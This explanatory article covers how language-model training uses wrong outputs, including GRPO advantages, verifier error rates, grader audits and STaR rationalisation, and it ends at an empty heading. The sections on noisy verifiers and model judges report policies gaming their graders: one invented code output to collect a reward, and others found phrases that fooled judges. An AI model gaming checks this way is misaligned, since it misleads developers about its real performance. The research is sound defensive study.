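# Learning from a model's own wrong outputs: rationalisation and negative examples

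## What training can do with a wrong answer

Much of a language model's training text comes from the model itself. The developer gives it a problem, collects one or more answers, and has a program, a person or another model grade them. The developer can discard the wrong answers or try to use them in one of two broad ways. In rationalisation, the model receives the correct answer, writes an explanation that leads to it, and trains on that explanation as though it had found the answer unaided. The other way is to treat the wrong answer as a negative example and lower the probability that the model will produce it again. Whether a wrong answer changes the model at all depends on which terms in a formula are zero, so a little arithmetic helps in understanding both methods.

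### How a model assigns probability to a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe its output at each step as a distribution over a vocabulary: every token the model knows gets a probability of coming next. To produce a response, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

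π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The symbol π stands for the policy, the usual name for the model in training when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A solution of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of only about 0.7%, so developers add logarithms instead. Because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, an update that makes one response less likely must make others more likely, and not necessarily good ones.

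Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same loss to a smaller set of prompts paired with responses worth imitating. The loss is the sum of −log π over the tokens of the response, where π is the probability the model gives each token, so reducing the loss makes that response more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the usual practice leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. Supervised fine-tuning cannot mark a response as bad, so if a failed attempt (a response sampled from the model that a grader marks wrong or unwanted) gets into the data, training makes it more likely too.

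### Rewards and preference pairs

A reward is a number assigned to a finished response. In mathematics and programming, it often comes from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. The verifier typically returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong, but some developers use +1 and −1, and this choice affects training.

Many tasks have no such check. For these, developers collect preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label that makes the better one the chosen response and the worse one the rejected response. A second network, the reward model, can then learn to give each response a score s. Lambert sets out the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

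P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_chosen − s_rejected))

If a reward model gives two responses the same score, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, its chance is about 73%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. A rejected response is therefore only worse than its partner and may still be acceptable, whereas a 0 from a verifier means that the response itself failed the check. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

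### Why a failed attempt can have no gradient

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so as to raise its average reward. The direction of the adjustment is the policy gradient:

∇J = average over sampled responses of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the model's parameters that most steeply raises the log-probability of response y. This factor is multiplied by the reward r. When the reward is 1, the update makes the response more likely, but when it is 0, the whole term is zero and the response contributes nothing to the update.

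In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) have a model write rationales (the reasoning before a final answer) and fine-tune it on those that end in the right answer. They show that filtering out the rest amounts to a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They also found that repeating this process stops improving the model once it no longer solves any new problems in the training set. The problems it still fails are the ones it has something left to learn from, but they contribute nothing to its training.

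If the verifier returns −1 for a wrong answer, the term becomes −∇ log π(y | x), a negative gradient that makes the failed attempt less likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits the objective with rewards of +1 and −1 into one part for correct responses and another for wrong ones. The first part resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successes, and the second does the reverse, lowering the likelihood of wrong responses.

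If correct answers earn +1, scoring wrong answers 0 or −1 gives an average gradient in the same direction. Because probabilities sum to one, ∇ log π(y | x) averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so adding or subtracting a constant (a baseline) from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. Rewards of +1 and −1 are twice the 0-or-1 reward, minus one, so with unlimited samples the two schemes would move the policy in the same direction. Real training draws only a handful of samples per problem, and when all of them are wrong, the 0-or-1 reward leaves the policy unchanged, while the +1 or −1 reward moves it away from every sampled answer.

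The cancellation also requires that the responses come from the policy as it now stands. Training of that kind is on-policy. It is off-policy when an older version of the policy, or a different model, wrote the responses. (Lambert points out that work on preference tuning uses "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the checkpoint at which tuning began.)

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model of 1.3 billion parameters on its own correct answers in two ways. One run drew all its answers from the starting model, and the other drew them from the model as it changed. The two runs performed similarly early on, but the second was well ahead later. Their new reinforcement learning method, which also penalises wrong answers, beat both. Shao and colleagues credit this to the way the method varies the size of rewards and penalties. They may be right, but the new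 method also took its rewards from a trained reward model, while the fine-tuning runs only checked whether the answer was correct, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

### One group of eight attempts

That new method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has since become a common choice for training models to reason. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and replaces each reward with an advantage, a measure of how the response did against the rest of its group:

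advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Subtracting the mean thus gives the wrong attempts a negative gradient, even though their reward was 0.

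| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO pushes down hard on a wrong attempt at a problem the policy nearly always solves, and lightly on one at a difficult problem. The upward and downward pushes within a group of attempts always balance. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average ∇ log π over the correct attempts and the average over the wrong ones. On this account, a failed attempt supplies the other side of a comparison. Their result covers the first update after sampling and leaves out two restraints that GRPO normally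 includes. One is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The other is clipping, which stops pushing a token down once its probability has fallen a set fraction below its value at the time of sampling.

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0. The standard deviation is also 0, which leaves the formula undefined. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) adopts the natural convention of setting every advantage in such a group to zero. The advantages are also zero when all eight attempts are correct, though this matters less.

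All-wrong groups are common on the problems a developer most wants the model to learn. If the policy solves a problem once in 100 tries, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. With 64 attempts, the chance is still 53%. Bay and Yearick applied this arithmetic to Big-Math, which records an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on each of 215,608 problems. At a group size of eight, 44% of groups would be all correct or all wrong, and so give no signal. The model failed all 64 recorded tries on 4% of the problems, and a larger group helps with those only if the true success rate is above zero.

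Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, counted only the groups in which all sixteen attempts at a problem were wrong during a GRPO run. These made up nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. This correlation is not good evidence that all-wrong groups hold a model back, since a weaker checkpoint will fail more problems outright whatever the cause of its weakness.

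Partial credit removes the zeros but creates another problem. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO gives a positive advantage to any attempt that scores above its group's average, even a wrong one. Suppose four attempts all fail and a grader scores them −1, −1, −1 and −0.6. The last has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer in the group of eight above, so training makes that wrong answer more likely.

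A fixed reference point avoids both problems. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every correct attempt +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group, so when all the attempts in a group are wrong, training pushes the model away from all of them. The analysis expresses the benefit in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable the policy is, while pass@k at large k measures whether it can produce a correct answer at all. For the problem solved once in 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one sample, 8% with eight and 63% with a hundred.

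Drawing only k responses gives a noisy figure, so Zhu and colleagues use a standard estimator: draw n responses, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. Two correct responses out of eight give an estimated pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@4 of 0.79. Training can move the ends of this scale separately. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several answers and did not raise pass@k, which Shao and colleagues took as a sign that it had made correct answers already within reach more frequent without adding new ability.

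With the fixed −1, the update from all-wrong groups raises pass@k for every k, as long as the policy has some chance of success and its parameters can change that chance. The proof covers small steps, averaged over many such groups. A single group makes its eight wrong answers less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other answers the policy already favours, which on a hard problem may well also be wrong.

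### The uses of a failed attempt

A developer can do more with a failed attempt than keep or discard it. Each option relies on the grader's verdict being correct and on a further assumption.

- Discard it and train on the successes. This assumes that the policy succeeds often enough, on hard problems too, for its successes to carry the training.
- Give the model the correct answer and train on the explanation it writes. This assumes that reasoning written with the answer in view will help a model that cannot see the answer. The text of the failed attempt plays no part; it only shows which problems need the treatment.
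- Have a copy of the model that can see the answer, or a worked solution, score the attempt token by token. This assumes that the copy's scores fall where the mistakes are, and do not merely reflect how one writes when one already knows the result.
- Push it down against a better response to the same prompt. This assumes that a better response exists and that the two differ in the respect that matters.
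- Push it down alone. This assumes that the probability it loses will mostly go to better responses.
- Train on the attempt together with its correction. This assumes that someone or something can find the error, and that the model will pick up the repair without also picking up the mistake.

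## Deciding which outputs count as wrong

Before a developer can use a failed attempt, a grader has to decide that it failed. Graders sometimes accept wrong outputs (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the false-positive rate ρ₀ as the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate ρ₁ as the share of right outputs that it rejects.

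In the earlier group of eight attempts, two were right. With accurate labels, GRPO gives each right attempt an advantage of +1.73. If the verifier rejects one of the two, that attempt gets −0.38, and training makes it less likely, along with the six wrong ones. If the verifier instead accepts both right attempts and one wrong one, all three get +1.29, and training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. If it rejects all eight, every reward is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

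### Random and systematic errors

Suppose errors fall at random, at the same rates on every problem. Cai and colleagues show that the average reward for an output is then

average reward = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true reward + ρ₀

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, right outputs earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The constant ρ₀ added to every reward doesn't affect the average gradient, and the smaller gap only scales it down, so the policy still moves in the right direction but more slowly.

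Real graders tend to fail on particular kinds of output, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid those. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimals, where exact grading is easy, and deliberately added errors to the grader. Moderate random errors slowed training without much changing the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in one common format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

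False positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the true sum, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so almost every attempt earned the reward and progress stalled. Accepting any response that contained the word "Certainly" also led to a plateau, though the model mostly added the word and went on reasoning correctly. When the word was "python", the model started writing code and making up the code's output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

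*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that false negatives and false positives can both make training settle early on a poor policy or collapse. In its programming experiments, some added problems had tests that failed even the official solution, and others had tests whose correctness nobody could confirm. The result may differ from the arithmetic one because a model can switch to another answer format, whereas no correct program can pass a faulty test.

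### Answer matching

The verifiers that compare mathematical answers usually work by hand-written rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such verifiers on four datasets. Over 99% of the answers the rules accepted were right, but on average the rules rejected 14% of right answers, and 22% on the harder Skywork-OR1 set. The problem grew with the strength of the model, since stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule. So an acceptance from these verifiers is reliable and a rejection is not, which is the wrong way round for learning from failures. (Other graders are reliable only when they reject, and they come up again under training on failures alone.)

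In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used two language models to regrade 226,000 responses that an answer matcher had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses correct, and a hand check of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, which depends on how many real mistakes the model that wrote the responses makes, as well as on the matcher. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) cites it as a false-negative rate, but a false-negative rate is the share of right answers that are rejected.

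Xu and colleagues also regraded the attempts from GRPO runs with groups of eight. At one point early in training, 50% of problems had no correct attempt according to the matcher, compared with 35% when language models did the grading. Some groups that supplied no gradient because the matcher marked every attempt wrong therefore contained right answers.

Verifiers often reject correct answers for trivial reasons. Xin rewrote 4,990 known answers without changing their meaning and tested four verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one widely used configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. Models do not produce these variants in the same proportions, so the percentages measure how brittle the verifiers are, not how often they fail in training. In the real responses that Xu and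 colleagues studied, the most common cause of failure was ordinary language in either the response or the reference answer.

Xin also found the kind of false positive that stalled training in the arithmetic experiment. One verifier allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

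A hybrid verifier can use a language model to review only the answers that the rules reject. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this verifier, its average score over six benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone.

### Unit tests

Tests for programs can be both too strict and too lax. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks in which a model reads a bug report and hidden tests grade its fix. Two language models examined each test condition, and the researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the report. By that standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these cases involved behaviour that was not requested in the report.

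The errors were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. In the training sample, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model failed in all eight tries had such an error, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The exact percentages are uncertain, because two of the researchers, working blind, both agreed with only 33 of 45 flagged conditions. But human labels from an earlier project show the same contrast, at 61% compared with 21%. When the team added the missing requirement to the bug report, the model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight tries.

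Zhang and colleagues then compared training on 512 original tasks with training on 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty. Training on the audited set gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two held-out benchmarks. Dropping the never-solved tasks from the original set did not produce a similar gain. Under GRPO, those tasks rarely supply a gradient, while the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves still reward fixes that happen to match the hidden tests. A fixed reward of −1 would be riskier because, on a never-solved task with a faulty test, it would push the policy away from correct fixes.

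Even benchmarks with specifications written by people have these faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or withdrew 480 of the original 731 tasks, about half of them for defects in the grading setup or the software environment.

False positives are common too, but their effect on training is less clear. Zhang and colleagues judged 26.1% of the distinct fixes that passed the tests to be wrong. New tests that caught a quarter of these made no detectable difference to held-out scores. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a separate experiment on short Python tasks, Zhang (2026) rewarded one set of runs using the original tests, about three per task, and another using roughly a hundred generated tests per task. The weak tests inflated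 the reward by 8.37 points, yet the runs that used them finished only 0.20 points behind on held-out tasks. About half of the rewarded false positives were definitely wrong code, but their share did not grow during training, whereas it did under Egashira and colleagues' near-miss rule. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a larger model with more training might still learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

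Adding tests can catch more wrong outputs but also cause correct ones to be rejected. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, another set of bug-fixing tasks. At first, the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the reference fix. After revision, the tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut acceptance of correct solutions from 100% to 80.52%.

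### Human comparisons and ties

A preference label only ranks two responses, so a judge comparing two proofs has to choose one and reject the other, even if both are correct or both are wrong.

Judges often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies about 39% of the 10,000 comparisons in the MultiPref dataset as disagreements. The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that one is preferred. If 60% of judges prefer response A to response B, the gap that fits is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But a dataset that records only the majority's choice omits the 40% who preferred B. The loss on that single label, −log P(A beats B), keeps falling as the gap widens, so training can push the gap well past 0.41. B then looks clearly worse, when it may only suit fewer people.

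The Bradley–Terry model also has no place for a tie, since the two responses' chances of winning always add up to 100%. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tried two alternatives. One of them, the Rao–Kupper model, gives a response with score s a strength λ = e^s and handicaps each side by a factor ν of at least 1:

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + ν λⱼ)

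With ν = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With a larger ν, the two win probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3, so that equal responses tie half the time. A response that scores one point higher than the other then wins about 48% of the time, ties 42% and loses 11%. Under Bradley–Terry, it would win 73% of the time and lose 27%.

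Chen and colleagues tested tie-aware versions of the DPO loss on translation and summarisation. For each source sentence, they sampled 32 translations, scored their quality automatically, and built one pair from the best and worst and another from the two closest in score. Ordinary DPO had to treat the slightly better translation in the close pair as a winner. Adding the close pairs lowered translation quality at nearly every distance from the reference model, and summarisation showed the same pattern. With the tie-aware losses, adding them did not cause this harm. DPO trains on a margin, which measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. A pair labelled as a win pushes the margin up, while under the tie-aware losses a pair labelled as a tie pulls it back towards zero.

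Developers often discard close pairs for this reason, but the experiment suggests they can keep them if they label them as ties. The result is less useful for handling disagreement between people, because software picked these ties for their near-equal quality, and two people with strong, opposite views about a response are not indifferent to it.

### Reward models and language models as judges

A reward model learns from preference labels, so it can inherit their errors and add its own. Its score has no natural pass mark, so a developer has to choose the threshold below which an output counts as wrong. A language model used as a judge can give a verdict directly, and can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer. But it can be easy to fool. Cai and colleagues cite false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for model-based verifiers, including GPT-4o, when the answer began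 with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

Training gives the policy many chances to find phrases that fool the judge. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to check answers that the rules had rejected. On a fixed test set, the share of right answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But in reinforcement learning, the policy found patterns that made the judge accept wrong answers. The best average score was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% using the judge without this fine-tuning. When the researchers tested a range of judges with empty characters and garbled text, those that wrote out reasoning before a verdict were easily fooled, while those that gave only a verdict were more resistant. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

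### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can reach a correct final answer through a lucky guess or two mistakes that cancel out. This was a problem for STaR, as the next section explains. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so rewarding the answer also reinforces any faulty steps before it.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, graded the reasoning as well. In their setup, the policy writes only the reasoning, and a frozen model reads it and produces the final answer or program. A reward model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1. It learned to do so from 6,000 groups, each with a good solution and several copies containing planted errors, such as a dropped case or a slip in arithmetic. The researchers also measured uplift, the frozen model's success rate with the reasoning minus its rate without it. The combined reward was

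0.5 × (final result correct) + 0.5 × (reasoning score) × (uplift)

Suppose a piece of reasoning raises the success rate from 40% to 80% and leads to a correct result. With a reasoning score of 0.9, its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.68. With a score of 0.3, its reward is 0.56. A reward based only on the result would be the same in both cases.

Across three models, this reward led to higher scores on every benchmark than training on the final result alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 52.3% to 54.9% on programming and from 64.7% to 69.2% on mathematics. Qwen3-4B gained less than one point on mathematics. The benchmarks count correct final results, so these gains show that grading the reasoning can help a model reach right answers, but not how often the reasoning behind those answers was sound. The two rewards differ in both the reasoning score and the uplift, so the comparison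 can't separate the effect of the score from that of the uplift.

### Auditing the grader before training

A hand audit can estimate both error rates. Suppose a verifier has graded 10,000 outputs from the starting model, accepting 4,000 and rejecting 6,000. The developer draws 200 from each pile at random and checks them, without looking at the verdicts. Of the rejections, 30 turn out to be right (15%), and of the acceptances, 10 turn out to be wrong (5%). Scaling up gives these estimates:

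| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 3,800 | 900 | 4,700 |
| Actually wrong | 200 | 5,100 | 5,300 |

The false-negative rate is 900/4,700, or about 19%, and the false-positive rate is 200/5,300, or about 4%. If the errors were random, they would shrink the gap in average reward between right and wrong outputs to about 0.77. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the sample's 15% estimate runs from 10.7% to 20.6%, or about 640 to 1,240 wrongly rejected outputs.

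The developer should then sort the mistakes by cause. If most of the 30 wrong rejections involve a trailing full stop, a small change to the parser will fix those. The developer should also sample problems with no accepted attempt separately, because Zhang and colleagues found many of them mislabelled.

Other checks depend on the grader:

- For answer matching, run known answers through the verifier in several equivalent forms, and then with small errors added.
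- For unit tests, have someone who has not seen the reference solution write one from the task description alone, as Dan and colleagues did for the instructions they revised. A failure suggests that the tests demand something the description leaves out. To look for false positives, sample solutions from the untrained model and run those that pass against extra tests. In the leaky-suite experiment, Zhang found that this predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong code.
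- For human comparisons, have several people label the same pairs, allow them to call a tie, and keep the individual votes.
- For a model-based judge, submit empty answers, garbled text and stock opening phrases, and see whether any pass.

The verifier's error rates can change as the policy changes, so the audit has to continue during training. Cai and colleagues send a random fraction of the verifier's rejections to a small language model, then divide the number it overturns by that fraction to estimate the total number of wrong rejections. If the model checks 10% of the rejections and overturns 12, the estimate is 120. Their method assumes the verifier's acceptances are correct, so it would miss a rise in false positives like the one Egashira and colleagues saw within 50 steps. Catching such a rise requires checking a fresh sample of acceptances as well.

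## Rationalisation: giving the model the answer and training on its explanation

Zelikman and colleagues introduced rationalisation as part of STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner), to get past the point where training on successes alone stops helping.

### The STaR loop

STaR needs a pretrained model, a large set of problems with answers but no worked solutions, and about ten examples with written-out reasoning to put in the prompt. One round has six steps:

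1. The model attempts every problem once, always choosing the most probable next token, and writes a rationale followed by an answer.
2. The software keeps the rationales whose answers match the answer key.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the software adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale and answer.
4. The software keeps the new rationale if it ends in the correct answer.
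5. The software deletes the hint, which leaves the original problem paired with the new rationale.
6. The developer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on both sets of rationales, and the resulting model makes the attempts in the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model in each round of training to avoid overfitting. *AdaSTaR* (2025) notes that several later versions continue from the latest model instead, and that some drop rationalisation and draw more samples per problem.

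One of the prompt examples for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. In the version for step 3, the word "CORRECT" appears in brackets beside "grocery cart". A person wrote the short rationale that follows, reasoning that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense for holding them. The model imitates this format on the questions it got wrong.

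Suppose the model had failed the grapes question by answering "fruit basket". Shown the question again with the correct option marked, it might write the same rationale. The training example would then be the question with its five options unmarked, followed by the rationale and "grocery cart (b)". Fine-tuning on this example makes the model more likely to produce that rationale and answer when no option is marked. The example includes "fruit basket" only as an option and doesn't explain why it is wrong. In the rationale, the model only asserts that the cart makes the most sense, which is easy to write when that option is marked as correct.

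### Results from 2022

The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that is very weak by present standards. Given worked examples in its prompt, it scored 36.6% on CommonsenseQA and 3.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After fine-tuning to give answers with no reasoning, it scored 60.0% and 5.8%. STaR improved on all of these:

| | Without rationalisation | With rationalisation |
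|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA accuracy | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Training questions used | 69.7% | 86.7%, of which 8.5 points from rationalisation |
| GSM8K accuracy | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Training problems used | 25.0% | 28.7%, of which 0.5 points from rationalisation |

CommonsenseQA has 9,741 training questions, so rationalisation supplied about 830 of them in the final round. That probably understates its contribution, because a model trained on a rationalised question may answer it correctly in the next round, and the question then counts as an unaided success. The gain of 3.7 points corresponds to about 45 of the 1,221 test questions. The gain was larger in a variant that left the worked examples out of the fine-tuning prompts, where accuracy was 60.9% without rationalisation and 69.9% with it.

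The GSM8K result is much weaker evidence. The gain is about eight test problems, and the run with rationalisation had ten extra iterations, so more training could explain the gain. Rationalisation supplied solutions for only about 37 of the 7,473 training problems, which suggests that GPT-J could rarely write a solution ending in the right number even when given that number.

Rationalisation helped most visibly with multi-digit addition, where the model wrote out each column and carry. After one round of fine-tuning, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. The model also improved on several lengths of sum at once, whereas without rationalisation it generally did badly on one length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. However, the runs with rationalisation began with 300 training steps instead of the usual 40, because the hints gave them more training data, so better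 examples don't fully explain the fast early improvement.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried a simpler way to find solutions to hard problems: sampling with more randomness. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, which make less probable tokens more common, this produced worse models than STaR's ordinary attempts alone. More samples reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and on addition the written working became nonsense. The finding holds less well for stronger models, whose random samples include more solutions with sound reasoning.

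### Drawing explanations from another distribution

Let x be the problem, r a rationale and y the correct answer. The policy's chance of answering correctly is a sum over every rationale it might write:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

An ordinary attempt draws r from p(r | x). To learn from a problem the policy usually fails, a developer would prefer to draw from the rationales it writes when it succeeds. Bayes' rule gives their distribution, the posterior:

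p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

If every rationale leads to a single answer, p(y | x, r) is either 1 or 0. The posterior then contains only the policy's successful rationales, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. For a problem the policy solves once in 100 tries, each successful rationale becomes 100 times as likely.

If a model answers a question correctly in 1% of its attempts, it needs 100 attempts on average to produce a rationale that reaches the correct answer. STaR instead prompts the model with both the question x and the answer y. The hinted model samples rationales r from q(r | x, y), which may differ from the posterior, the distribution of unhinted rationales that reach y. Zelikman and colleagues describe rationalisation as an off-policy estimate, in which the hinted model proposes the samples. The standard correction weights each successful sample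 by p(r | x) / q(r | x, y), where p is the model without the hint, but STaR omits this and weights every accepted rationale equally.

Suppose two rationales reach the right answer, one by deriving it and the other by only asserting it. The policy writes the derivation with probability 0.008 unaided and 0.1 with the hint, and the assertion with probability 0.002 unaided and 0.6 with the hint. The derivation therefore makes up 80% of unaided successes but only 14% of hinted ones. Weighting each hinted rationale by its unaided probability divided by its hinted probability, which gives 0.08 for the derivation and 0.0033 for the assertion, would restore the original proportions. Without these weights, training mostly reinforces the assertion.

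### TRICE: what an exact treatment requires

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, set out to maximise the average of log p(y | x) over the training questions. Its gradient for one question is

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x, y) · ∇ log p(r | x)

So if the rationales came from the posterior, training on them with no hint in the prompt would be right. STaR's objective also differs in that it raises p(y | x) rather than log p(y | x), which multiplies the gradient by p(y | x). A question the model answers correctly 1% of the time then counts for one ninetieth as much as one it answers correctly 90% of the time. Phan and colleagues see this as a reason STaR stops progressing on hard questions.

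They first tried the standard correction, which trains a second model, the guide, to write rationales when given the answer. Each rationale's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and most of these ratios are below 1, so long rationales received tiny weights. Training drifted towards empty rationales.

Careful tuning sometimes prevented that, but the guide then wrote much the same reasoning as the unhinted model, including its mistakes, and added the correct answer at the end. In one such run, Phan and colleagues measured how far the guide's distribution differed from the unhinted model's, on a scale where identical distributions score zero. The difference was 0.61 over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer.

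Their own method, TRICE, uses a hint only at the start. It stores one rationale for each question, written with the answer in view. From then on, whenever a question comes up in training:

1. The current policy writes a new rationale without a hint.
2. If the new rationale is correct, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
3. The update raises the probability of the stored rationale, provided that it is correct.
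4. The update also subtracts β times the gradient for the new rationale, where β is roughly the policy's current success rate on the other questions in the batch.

If the new rationale is correct, it is also the stored one, and the two terms combine into an upward push of size 1 − β. If it is wrong, the stored rationale gets a full upward push and the wrong one gets a downward push of size β. The downward push is a tenth as strong as the upward one at a success rate of 10%, and nine tenths as strong at 90%. Like the baselines described earlier, the subtraction reduces the gradient's noise without changing its average. TRICE therefore uses incorrect rationales only to estimate the same update more precisely.

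Even so, the effect was substantial. Phan and colleagues tested TRICE with PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, and trained only a prompt, not the model's weights. The table shows accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard (27 reasoning tasks) and GSM8K. In rejection sampling, the model makes several unaided attempts at each question and trains on the correct ones.

| | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
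| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE, correct rationales only | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE, with incorrect rationales | 72.8% | 74.7% |

STaR did poorly for more than one reason. By the end, it had correct rationales for 80.2% of the GSM8K training problems, while TRICE had them for almost 99%. Most BIG-Bench Hard tasks had only 150 training questions, and STaR memorised its rationales for them so thoroughly that each new round would have reproduced the same text. On GSM8K, rejection sampling, which uses no hints, beat both methods, although it learned more slowly than TRICE. A model that succeeds reasonably often may not need rationalisation.

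TRICE is also least exact on the problems rationalisation is meant to help with. If the policy solves a question once in 100 tries, the stored rationale changes about once in 100 visits. If it never solves the question, the original hinted rationale is never replaced. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* instead fine-tunes a model to sample from the posterior, using a form of reinforcement learning that favours variety.

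### When the assumptions fail

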